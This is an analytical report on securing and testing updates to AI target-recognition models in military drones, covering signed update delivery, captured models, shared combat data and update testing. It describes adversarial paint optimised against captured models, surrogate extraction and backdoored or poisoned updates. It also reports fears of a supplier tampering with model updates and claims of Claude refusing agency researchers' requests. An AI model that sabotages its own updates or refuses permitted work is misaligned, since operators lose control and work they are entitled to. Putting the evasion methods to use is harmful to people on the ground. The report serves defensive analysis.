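1. It looks for a newer root list, and accepts one only if enough holders of both the old and the new root keys have signed it.
2. It gets the latest timestamp and checks the signature, the expiry date and the number, which must not be lower than the last one it accepted.
3. It checks that the snapshot is the one the timestamp names, and that none of the version numbers in it has gone down.
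4. It makes the same kinds of checks on the list of approved files.
5. It downloads version 42, compares the length and hash with the list, and installs the file only if both match.

The version numbers in these steps block replayed updates because the module stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any update without a higher one. If an army wants an old version back, for example because the enemy has taken its nets off again, it can re-sign the old weights and release them as version 43.

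An enemy with a stolen key could issue a timestamp numbered one million, so that the drones reject every later genuine timestamp as too old. Under TUF, the root role replaces the stolen key, and the devices then discard the numbers they stored under it and start counting again.

Using separate keys limits what an attacker can do with a stolen one. The timestamp key signs so often that it has to be on a connected server, which makes it the easiest to steal. But someone who has only that key cannot approve a new file. At worst, they can hold drones at an old version or disrupt the drones' counters. Engineers can keep the targets keys offline and use them only when releasing a version.

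Frequent updates make it harder to keep the signing key offline. Engineers who release a version every two months can fetch the key from a safe each time, but those who release one every day will be tempted to leave it on the build server, where an intruder can use it. TUF partly remedies this by letting the targets role delegate narrow powers. For example, a key on the build server might be valid only for sound-detection models, so a thief could not use it to sign drone software.

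Securing the update procedure doesn't help if an enemy writes software directly into a device's memory. Hardware that checks software at start-up guards against this. The manufacturer burns a public key, or the hash of one, permanently into the chip. When the device powers up, a small program that nobody can rewrite uses it to check the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. Developers need to include the model's weights in this chain, because they are often in a separate data file that nothing checks at start-up.

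A drone needs only public keys for these checks, so capturing one does not let the enemy sign updates, though the drone may contain other secret keys. The protection that start-up checks give also depends on how well they are designed. Hackers created the 1001 firmware by getting round a large manufacturer's restrictions on drones in their possession.

| Protection | What it stops | What still gets through |
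|---|---|---|
| Signature on the file | Files that someone forged or altered after signing | Old versions, and changes made before signing |
| Separate keys for separate roles | A single stolen key that gives control of everything | Theft of enough keys at the same time |
| Version counter | Replayed old versions | An enemy who holds back new versions |
| Expiry date | An enemy who secretly holds back new versions for a long time | Open blocking of the link |
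| Check at start-up | Software written to the device outside the update procedure | Faults in properly signed software |

All five protections would accept a properly signed model that engineers had trained on corrupted data. Suppose the enemy staged scenes and the engineers unknowingly trained version 42 on them. The hash matches, the right people have signed, the version number is the highest so far, and the chip accepts the file. The checks confirm only that the file is the one the developer released, which in this case is a poisoned model. A secure delivery system would deliver it to the whole fleet quickly and reliably.

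Engineers can also sign their datasets and the records of where each picture came from. This makes it harder for an intruder to rewrite those records, but it does not expose a staged scene either.

### When the link is down

TUF works best on computers that are online most of the time. Suppose each timestamp expires after one day. A courier leaves the depot on Monday with version 42 on a memory card and reaches the front on Friday. The drones reject the update because its timestamp expired on Tuesday.

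The army could make timestamps valid for 14 days, long enough for the slowest courier. But an enemy who controls a terminal could then keep the drones on an old version for up to 14 days before an expired timestamp revealed the problem. That delay is as long as the two weeks of testing that people who want fast updates object to. A navy whose underwater drones spend weeks out of contact would need longer validity periods, so it makes sense to set them separately for each kind of equipment.

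When the date passes, the drone should warn its crew and keep using the model it has. If it switched the model off, the enemy could disable the drone by jamming the link for long enough. The warning will be less useful under heavy jamming, though, because drones that nobody has tampered with will show it too, and crews may learn to ignore it.

Expiry dates also depend on the device's clock. Many drones take the time from satellite navigation signals, which electronic warfare units can imitate. A false signal can make valid updates look expired by moving the clock forward, or make expired ones look valid by moving it back. A module can limit backward shifts by never setting its clock earlier than the date of the last update it accepted. Version counters avoid this problem because they need neither a clock nor a link.

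Disconnection is most dangerous when someone has stolen a key. Suppose an enemy steals the only targets key on Monday, and the root role withdraws it on Tuesday. Drones that receive the withdrawal notice that day will reject anything the thief signs. A drone that stays in its box until the following Monday will accept a forged update for another six days. The enemy can lengthen this period by jamming the link that carries the notice, and someone who hands a forged card to a workshop will leave the notice off it.

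An army that expects long gaps between connections can require two targets keys for every release, so that a thief must steal both to sign one. It can also rely on the workshop laptop to check updates, since the laptop is online more often than the drones and may receive notice of a stolen key's withdrawal first. Uptane, an adaptation of TUF for cars, works partly this way. The car's main computer runs the full set of checks, and weaker computers in the car can run a shorter set of their own. Relying on the laptop does not help if the enemy holds both the laptop and the stolen key.

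### The supplier's own power over updates

These protections assume that the people who hold the keys are on the army's side. DJI opposes military use of its drones and has stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine. Russian soldiers got around its restrictions by installing the 1001 firmware, and then depended on the group that ran the 1001 servers.

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, went to court in a dispute about a supplier's power. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary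 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon issued the formal designations in early March, under two different laws.

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations. He also warned of drift, meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

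Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said that the company only hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, and afterwards cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Ramasamy works for one of the parties, but the government submitted no evidence against his account.

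The government then changed its argument. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a deployed model, but argued that the company might manipulate future updates. Michael's second declaration, dated 24 March, discussed only updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliberately supply a corrupted new version.

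The two sides thus ended up disagreeing little about the technology. Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, but it makes the next version. On the ordinary commercial service, by contrast, Anthropic's safeguards can sometimes intervene while a customer is using the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

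Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. She noted that many suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would miss them.

A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law covers "any person" who may manipulate a system. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain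 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse during an operation. The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

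The majority's point about training and updates applies to any company that trains models for an army. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound. The Pentagon can legitimately consider trust when choosing a supplier, but it would have to test a replacement's updates just as carefully.

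The dispute was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. For now, Lin's injunction blocks one designation but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

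An army can limit a supplier's power over updates without deciding how far to trust the supplier. It can set its equipment to accept only files with two signatures: the supplier's, which shows where the file came from, and the army's, which shows that its testers have approved it. The supplier then cannot update a drone without the army's agreement, and if the two fall out, the drones keep the last approved version. But the supplier can still do harm by withholding new versions, because the last approved one will go out of date.

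## What an enemy learns from captured drones and shared datasets

A model that reaches a drone safely may be in enemy hands a few hours later. Drones get lost when jammed, run out of battery or hit the ground without exploding, and soldiers on both sides collect them. If a brigade launches 100 drones a day and the enemy recovers a readable computer from one in 200, it gets one every two days on average.

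### What a recovered drone may hold

| Item | What an enemy could learn | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to any picture, including pictures of the enemy's own camouflage | When a sufficiently different version replaces them |
| List of target classes | Which objects the model looks for, and which it cannot name | When engineers change the classes |
| Maps and terrain images | Where the crew meant the drone to fly | When the army changes its routes |
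| Secret keys | How to read the drone's messages or decrypt its files | When the army withdraws the keys, except for old messages and files |
| Logs and recorded video | Where the drone took off and what it saw | When crews move and change their habits |
| Hardware | Who supplies the parts, and how the drone navigates | When the manufacturer redesigns the drone |

Even a list of the classes a model recognizes can help an enemy. The recognition module ZIR has separate classes for trucks, civilian cars and minivans. An enemy that knew this might disguise its trucks as vans, which would also put people in real vans in more danger.

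### The Russian V2U

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use around Sumy. The agency claims the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone's computer is a small Chinese board with a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia.

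The drone also carries a 128-gigabyte drive of images, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The agency suggested that the V2U navigates by comparing these images with its camera view. A LiDAR sensor points at the ground, perhaps to match the shape of the terrain to a stored map. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module, which Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* takes as a sign that Ukrainian jamming has made the Russians give up on satellite navigation. A modem holds a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that a pilot can use this connection to take manual control.

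Ukraine can act on much of what it learns from captured Russian drones. It can press other governments to sanction the suppliers, and its mobile operators could look for SIM cards that move across the country at the speed of a drone. Images stored on the drones may show which areas the Russians planned to fly over.

None of this requires reading the model's weights. The claim that the drone can choose its own targets is harder to judge, because a Jetson module shows that the drone can run a model but not how good the model is. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers trained the models well, but warns that this claim probably needs a lot of qualification. Ukrainian engineers could test a recovered model by running it on pictures of their own vehicles. If they have, they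 have good reason not to announce it, since the Russians would then replace the model.

### PIN codes and encryption

CSIS describes two protections in Ukrainian drones. The lock-on system VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who finds the drone can't use its targeting function without the code. Developers also encrypt the onboard software. CSIS concludes that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software significantly slower to copy. CSIS does not estimate the delay, and it relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, not on attempts to break the encryption.

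A PIN locks a function, but it doesn't by itself hide the files on the chip. The crew will have entered the PIN before the drone comes down, so the module has to lock again when it loses power. It must also limit guesses, because a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities.

Encrypting the model's weights does not fully protect them, because the drone must carry the key in flight to decrypt and use them. Developers can keep the key in a protected part of the chip, or have the crew load it before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. If all drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it once can read the model on every drone it captures.

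Encryption also doesn't hide a model's outputs. Someone with a working module can show it pictures, record the outputs and train a surrogate model to reproduce them. The PIN helps because a locked module produces no outputs.

Both protections are less useful if the enemy can get a similar model elsewhere. Many Ukrainian developers start from public vision models, and Russian engineers can download the same ones.

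### From a captured model to evasion

An enemy choosing a paint scheme for its trucks wants the one that causes the most errors:

Choose δ from S to maximise the average of L(w, t(x + δ), y) over all views t

Here x is the appearance of the truck, y is its correct label and δ is the change the paint makes. S is the set of changes a workshop could make. L is the error of a model with weights w. Each view t is a combination of distance, angle and light, because the paint has to work from wherever the drone approaches.

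An attacker who poisons training data has to predict how training will change the model's weights. In an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model, the weights are already fixed, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how each part of an image affects the model's error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights.

Without a copy of the drone's model or a surrogate for it, the enemy has to paint a pattern on a truck, wait for a drone and see whether the truck survives. Even if it does, the drone may have missed because of wind or a bad camera. With a copy, a technician can try thousands of patterns on a computer and paint only the best few on real trucks. Those still need field tests because a pattern that works on a screen may fail in mud or low sun.

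### Why an attack may work on a related model

A captured model can help an enemy even if drones now fly with a different one. Two models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, such as a truck's wheels or the straight edge of its cargo bed. Paint that hides these features from the captured model may therefore also hide them from the current one. Researchers call this effect transfer.

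A very simple detector illustrates how alike two versions must be for the same paint to fool both. It multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and reports a truck if the score is above zero. For a given amount of change, the most effective paint for hiding a truck shifts the features in the opposite direction to the weights. If a new version's weights have the same overall size, that paint lowers the new score by the original amount multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the old and new weights.

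Suppose an unpainted truck scores 5 on both versions, and the paint lowers the old version's score by 8, so the old version misses the truck. If cos θ is 0.9, the new version's score falls by 7.2 and it misses the truck too. If cos θ is 0.5, the score falls by only 4 and the new version still finds the truck. The new version finds the truck only if cos θ is below 0.625, which means an angle of more than about 51 degrees.

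Real detectors are more complicated, and the angle would vary from picture to picture. But engineers often retrain from the previous weights with a little new data, so successive versions may well be similar enough for the paint to keep working.

Parsons and Li's LiDAR experiment offers only weak, mixed evidence on whether an attack designed on one model works on another. An object they designed on a surrogate model clearly outperformed a random one on only one of two detectors. The evidence is also limited because they studied poisoning and compared different detectors rather than successive versions of one.

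### Replacement as protection

Supporters of fast updates can argue that the risk of capture is a reason to update often. If the enemy needs 20 days to extract a model from a captured drone, design a paint scheme that fools it and paint its trucks, an army that replaces its model every 20 days will always have moved to a new version by the time the paint is applied.

The value of this depends on transfer. Suppose the enemy captures each version on its first day and needs C days to prepare new paint, while the army releases a version every R days, with R at least as large as C. The paint lowers detection by d points on the version it was designed for, and by a fraction τ of that on the next one. The average loss is:

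d × [τ × C/R + (1 − C/R)]

The table uses a 25-point loss and 20 days of preparation. All the inputs are invented.

| New version | Average loss if the paint has no effect on the next version | Average loss if 90% of the effect carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60 days | 16.7 points | 24.2 points |
| Every 20 days | 0 points | 22.5 points |

If nothing carries over, the faster schedule saves almost 17 points. If 90% carries over, it saves less than 2, even though the army must test and deliver three times as many versions.

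An army can estimate τ without waiting for an enemy. Its engineers can design paint that hides trucks from version 41, apply it to a few trucks and count how many are detected by versions 42, 43 and 44. The result would depend on what changed between versions. The paint may stop working if engineers trained version 42 on pictures of the painted trucks, but it may work as well as before if they retrained the model only to recognise snow.

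Engineers can also make versions differ on purpose, for example by starting from another public model or by putting two different models on drones in the same attack. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, since one model will usually be better than the other. Small specialised models could also help, because paint designed against the model for one camera may not work against the model for another.

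Frequent replacement also gives an enemy more versions to compare. Attackers of ordinary software study what an update changed to find the fault it repaired, then exploit that fault on machines without the update. An enemy with two versions of a recognition model could run both on the same photographs. If only the new version finds trucks under a certain net, the enemy knows that the army has discovered the net, and that the net still works against drones with the old version.

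Updating a drone's model weights does not protect the other items in the table of what a drone holds. Even if the Russians retrained the V2U's model every week, Ukraine would still know who makes the drone's parts and how it navigates.

### Avengers AI Labs

An enemy that obtained the training data could also build a surrogate model without capturing a drone. More companies now work with that data. When Ukraine opened its combat data to allies in March 2026, it planned to give each company only the data selected for its needs and keep the full database under government control, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's world-beating combat library opens for business*.

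Britain was the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform where companies train models on this data. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* announced the agreement on 24 August 2026. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, Livingstone reports. About 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarises a New York Times report.

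The platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, most of them from Delta, the military's digital map. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine calls them frames in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, though some reports call them videos, which would make the collection far larger. Five million frames would make about 56 hours of continuous video at 25 frames a second. Developers can select narrow categories such as tanks in winter or trucks at night.

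Russia would gain a lot from this archive. The Record reports that, according to the Ukrainian ministry, systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets. The labelled pictures would show Russian commanders which of their camouflage had failed. By comparing the archive with their own records of vehicle positions, they might also work out which camouflage had succeeded.

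According to Livingstone, the ministry protects the data by anonymising it, delaying its release, and making British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download it. Companies do not watch the footage directly, according to Слово и дело's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), another summary of the New York Times report. They train models in an isolated environment on encrypted cloud servers outside Ukraine.

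The perimeter protects the images better than the models trained on them, because the finished models have to leave it. Companies get the data free but must license the resulting software to Ukraine's military, so some of their models will probably fly on drones that Russian troops can capture. Models trained on the same archive may also share weaknesses, so a captured drone carrying one company's model could help the Russians fool another's. The ministry could reduce this risk by testing whether paint designed to fool one company's model also fools the others.

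### The cost of delayed data

Sharing data only after a delay protects soldiers, because a picture of a trench is less dangerous to them once they have left it. But it also means that partners train on older data, since even material that arrives every day may already be weeks old.

Livingstone does not say how long the delay is. C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact* reports that drone designs on Ukraine's battlefields change about every six weeks. If each new design lowered a drone-detection model's accuracy by 25 points until engineers fielded a retrained version, and they needed 6 days to do so, the average loss over the six weeks would be 3.6 points. Data arriving three weeks late would extend the 6 days to 27 and raise the average loss to 16.1 points.

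Many redesigns would do less harm than that, and the six-week figure doesn't measure how often camouflage changes. Even so, a delay of a few weeks could cancel most of the benefit of fast retraining. The ministry could set different delays for different pictures. A close-up of a new Russian drone against the sky reveals little about Ukrainian positions, so the ministry could share it with companies almost immediately and hold back wide views of the front for longer.

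British companies preparing for other wars may care less about the delay, because their data will be old by the time they use it. But Слово и дело reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous systems, told the New York Times that the data may be less useful in conflicts with other weapons and equipment.

### Private footage and export controls

Companies can also get combat footage from a private supplier. In June 2026, the Virginia data-labelling firm Enabled Intelligence began offering drone footage from Ukraine to government and commercial customers, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Kyiv Post lists defence companies, military organisations and NATO members among those who can obtain it.

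The company's half a million hours of video is about 9,000 times as much as the Avengers' frames, which amount to 56 hours. The difference in usefulness is probably much smaller, because an hour of video can contain 90,000 nearly identical frames of one field. At least some of the company's footage is labeled, as the Avengers' frames are. For security, it matters more whether customers receive their own copies. If they do, an enemy needs to break into only one customer's computers, and the supplier cannot get the footage back.

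Governments could control combat data the way they control arms, by requiring a licence for each transfer and permission before the recipient passes it on. This would at least create a record of who has which data. But an unauthorised transfer would be harder to detect than a missing missile, because copying a dataset leaves the original in place. Licensing each new batch separately would also mean the data was even older when it arrived, though a government could avoid this by licensing a company once for a continuing supply.

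Arms exporters often have to consider whether a buyer might use the weapons to break the laws of war. Ukraine's data agreements contain no separate human-rights provisions, Слово и дело reports, and Ukrainian officials think the governments that receive access are responsible for obeying the Geneva Conventions. Any export controls that governments adopt should cover trained models as well as footage. Otherwise a company that cannot download images from Avengers AI Labs could still sell a model trained on them.

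## How to test updates quickly and decide how often to send them

Once engineers have retrained a model, someone has to decide how long to test it while soldiers keep using the old version. Weapons rules set a minimum amount of testing, though it is unclear how much of that applies to a retrained model. Beyond that minimum, the right amount depends on what a test can show and how fast the old version is losing accuracy.

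### What the rules require after a change

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After a weapon has passed its first operational tests, the directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system" to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.

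The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Before the most autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that engineers can do this quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later.

Those weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are exempt from this review, though not from testing. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would be exempt, but one that looks for any tank of a certain model would not be, because the directive does not count a type of target as something the operator has selected.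 In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the review.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or software that isn't part of a weapon, so it wouldn't apply to listening stations like Zvook's. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and commands other weapons. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, many more models would need testing after each change.

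In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no news of a new version seems to have appeared by December, so the 2023 text is the best guide.

The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that could send new weights straight to a drone would break this rule. Congress may add its own requirements. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved such rules, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

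International law requires a separate legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon. Article 36 refers only to a "new" weapon, without defining the word.

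### Whether retraining counts as a change

The directive's testing requirement probably covers model updates, because "any further changes" is a broad phrase and new weights can alter what a weapon attacks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, warns that periodic retraining can change a system after deployment, and calls for monitoring, periodic retesting and careful version control. But the directive requires only "appropriate" testing, so an afternoon of automated tests might qualify.

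It is harder to say whether a retrained model needs a new senior review. Retraining changes the weights but usually not the program code, so officials would have to decide whether weights are part of the "system algorithms". Retraining a model to detect targets through new nets is also a response to changed enemy countermeasures, which are on the directive's list. If three senior officials had to approve every such update twice, weekly updates would be impossible.

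Under a more workable reading, the first approval covers a range of targets and countermeasures, and retraining within that range needs only tests. Adding more pictures of the same trucks in snow would stay within the range, but adding a new class of target would not. The directive allows this reading but sets no threshold for when a change needs a new approval.

Legal reviews raise a similar problem, because nobody knows how much review a new version needs until someone has tested it. Lawyers have little to consider if the version only recognises the same trucks through nets, but a lot if it mistakes more ambulances for armoured vehicles. They could therefore set a limit in advance, such as the highest acceptable rate of mistakes about ambulances, and look again only at versions that exceed it.

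Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons has the same difficulty. It bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Someone has to test a retrained model to learn whether it creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. Officials can give temporary approval when tests show low or manageable risk. These provisions suit frequent updates better than the directive does, but they apply only to counter-drone systems. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent,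 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

A retrained model stays the same until the next update, so testers can examine the version that soldiers will use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that certification means less for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because its behaviour may change after the test.

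### What a test can establish

Most tests of a new version ask whether it is worse than the old one. If the true detection rates are p₁ and p₂ and testers try each version on its own set of targets, the number of labelled targets needed for each is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two numbers in the first bracket depend on how sure testers want to be. With these values, the testers have a 5% chance of rejecting a version that is just as good as the old one, and an 80% chance of noticing a drop from p₁ to p₂.

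| Drop in detection | Labelled targets needed for each version |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | About 155 |
| From 90% to 85% | About 540 |
| From 90% to 89% | About 11,600 |

A brigade could probably find 540 labelled trucks in an archive, but few armies could label 11,600 new ones every week. Tests will therefore miss small losses. If five updates in a row each lower the score by 1 point, a test that compares each version only with the one before will probably miss the 5-point decline. Testers should also compare new versions with one from several months earlier.

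The formula assumes that the targets are independent. A video with 540 frames of the same truck is closer to one target than to 540, because a model that misses the truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The targets must also resemble those the drones will meet. If only 54 of 540 targets are under nets and the model finds 80% of these, its true rate for netted vehicles could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

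This is a serious problem just after the enemy changes something. If a model finds the truck in 10 of a dozen pictures of a new screen, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. A quick test can show that a new version still recognises old targets, but it provides little evidence of how well it recognises the new target that prompted the update.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. A version that attacks the wrong vehicle in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 300 trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A version that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate near 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

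Running more trials won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears in them, and the backdoored update may even score better than the old version. Testers can try likely triggers, such as unusual painted symbols, but a model that passes may still respond to triggers they didn't think of.

### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a new version still gets right what the old one got right. Engineers keep a fixed collection of labelled pictures and automatically run every new version on it, which might take minutes. For a truck detector, the collection would include pictures from every season of trucks with and without netting, the army's own vehicles, ambulances and plenty of empty fields.

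When a new version does significantly worse on one category, engineers can retest that category on fresh pictures instead of rejecting the version immediately. With 20 categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, automatic rejection would block 64% of sound versions (1 − 0.95²⁰). Engineers can save strict limits for the worst mistakes, such as attacking ambulances.

The test has to include the software around the model. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues studied machine-learning products with millions of users and found that other programs often depended on a model's outputs following a familiar pattern. Suppose a drone attacks only when its model is at least 80% confident. If a new version of the model recognises just as many trucks but gives lower confidence scores, the drone will attack fewer of them.

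A fixed collection of test pictures slowly becomes less useful. Engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will fit it to those pictures, so someone else should hold part of the collection and show them only the results. Some labels will also become wrong, as when a captured tank changes sides.

To avoid repeating every test, Kapusta and colleagues propose that developers make explicit claims, such as "the drone will stop its attack if it loses the target", and attach the evidence for each. After retraining, testers could repeat only the tests that depend on the weights. Tests of the battery would still be valid, but most claims about targets would need new evidence.

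### Side-by-side running, trials and rollback

Engineers can learn more from the same number of labels by running the old and new versions on the same video. Only the old version's answers reach the crew, while a computer records where the two disagree. Labellers can then check only the disagreements, because pictures that both versions get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better.

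For example, if the old version finds 90% of trucks and the new one 85%, the old version alone might find 7% of all trucks and the new version alone 2%. About 250 targets would then be enough to detect the drop, instead of 540 for each version, and the versions would disagree on only about two dozen of them. This saves a lot of labelling, but it shows only which version is better. It doesn't reveal trucks that both versions miss, or a backdoor that both learned from the same archive.

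Small drones may lack the computing power to run two models at once, but engineers can run both on recorded video in a workshop. Evtimov and colleagues found companies running old and new versions in parallel because programs that used stored results from the old model could not switch until the new one had produced enough results of its own. This delayed security fixes.

The next step is to give the new version to a few units. The brigade in the earlier example, which hits with 80 of its 100 drones a day, could put the new version on 20 of them each day. If the version is so faulty that every drone misses, the crews will know within hours, because a sound version would miss five times in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. If it lowers the hit rate to 60%, the brigade would need about 60 flights, or three days' worth, to be reasonably sure.

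The brigade should choose the 20 drones at random each day, because if the best pilots get the new version, it will look better than it is. A trial in one place is also weak evidence of how the new version will perform on other terrain. And a trial may miss a backdoor, since the enemy can wait to trigger it until every brigade has installed the new version.

Rollback means returning a device to an earlier version. The fastest method is to keep the old and new versions on the drone and let the crew switch between them, though this takes extra memory and gives an enemy who captures the drone two models to study. Without a stored earlier version, a drone with no data link has to go back to a workshop to be rolled back. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the lack of rollback as a separate weakness and notes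 that an insider might deliberately prevent it.

Engineers can restore an old version only if they know which weights, code and camera settings belong to it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a 2026 instruction that requires records of the models, versions and main datasets that developers use to generate or test software. Retrained target-recognition models need similar records, though the instruction was not written for them.

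Sometimes engineers can leave the model unchanged and protect it with separate defensive programs. Evtimov and colleagues found this more practical because engineers can replace those programs quickly. If a paint pattern fools a truck detector, engineers could send out a small program that warns the crew when the pattern appears, then take longer to test a retrained detector.

Trials and rollback both depend on someone monitoring how the new version performs. Without monitoring, a programme has no good way to decide when to roll back. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 10 projects are a small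 share of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

### Operators' trust after an update

Crews learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model. Accuracy recovered as users learned how the new version behaved.

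An invented example shows how a better model can lead to worse results. The old version is right in 98% of its alerts in open fields and 70% in woods, so the crew has learned to trust it in fields and to check every alert in woods. The new version is right in 90% of its alerts in fields and 95% in woods.

| | Wrong alerts in fields, out of 100 | Wrong alerts in woods, out of 100 | Wrong alerts the crew acts on |
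|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| New version | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The new version makes 15 errors instead of 32. But if the crew keeps checking only the woods, and catches every error there, it acts on five times as many wrong alerts as before.

Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Releasing a version to a few units first makes this worse in one respect, because crews share advice, and a tip from a brigade with the old version may be wrong for a brigade with the new one.

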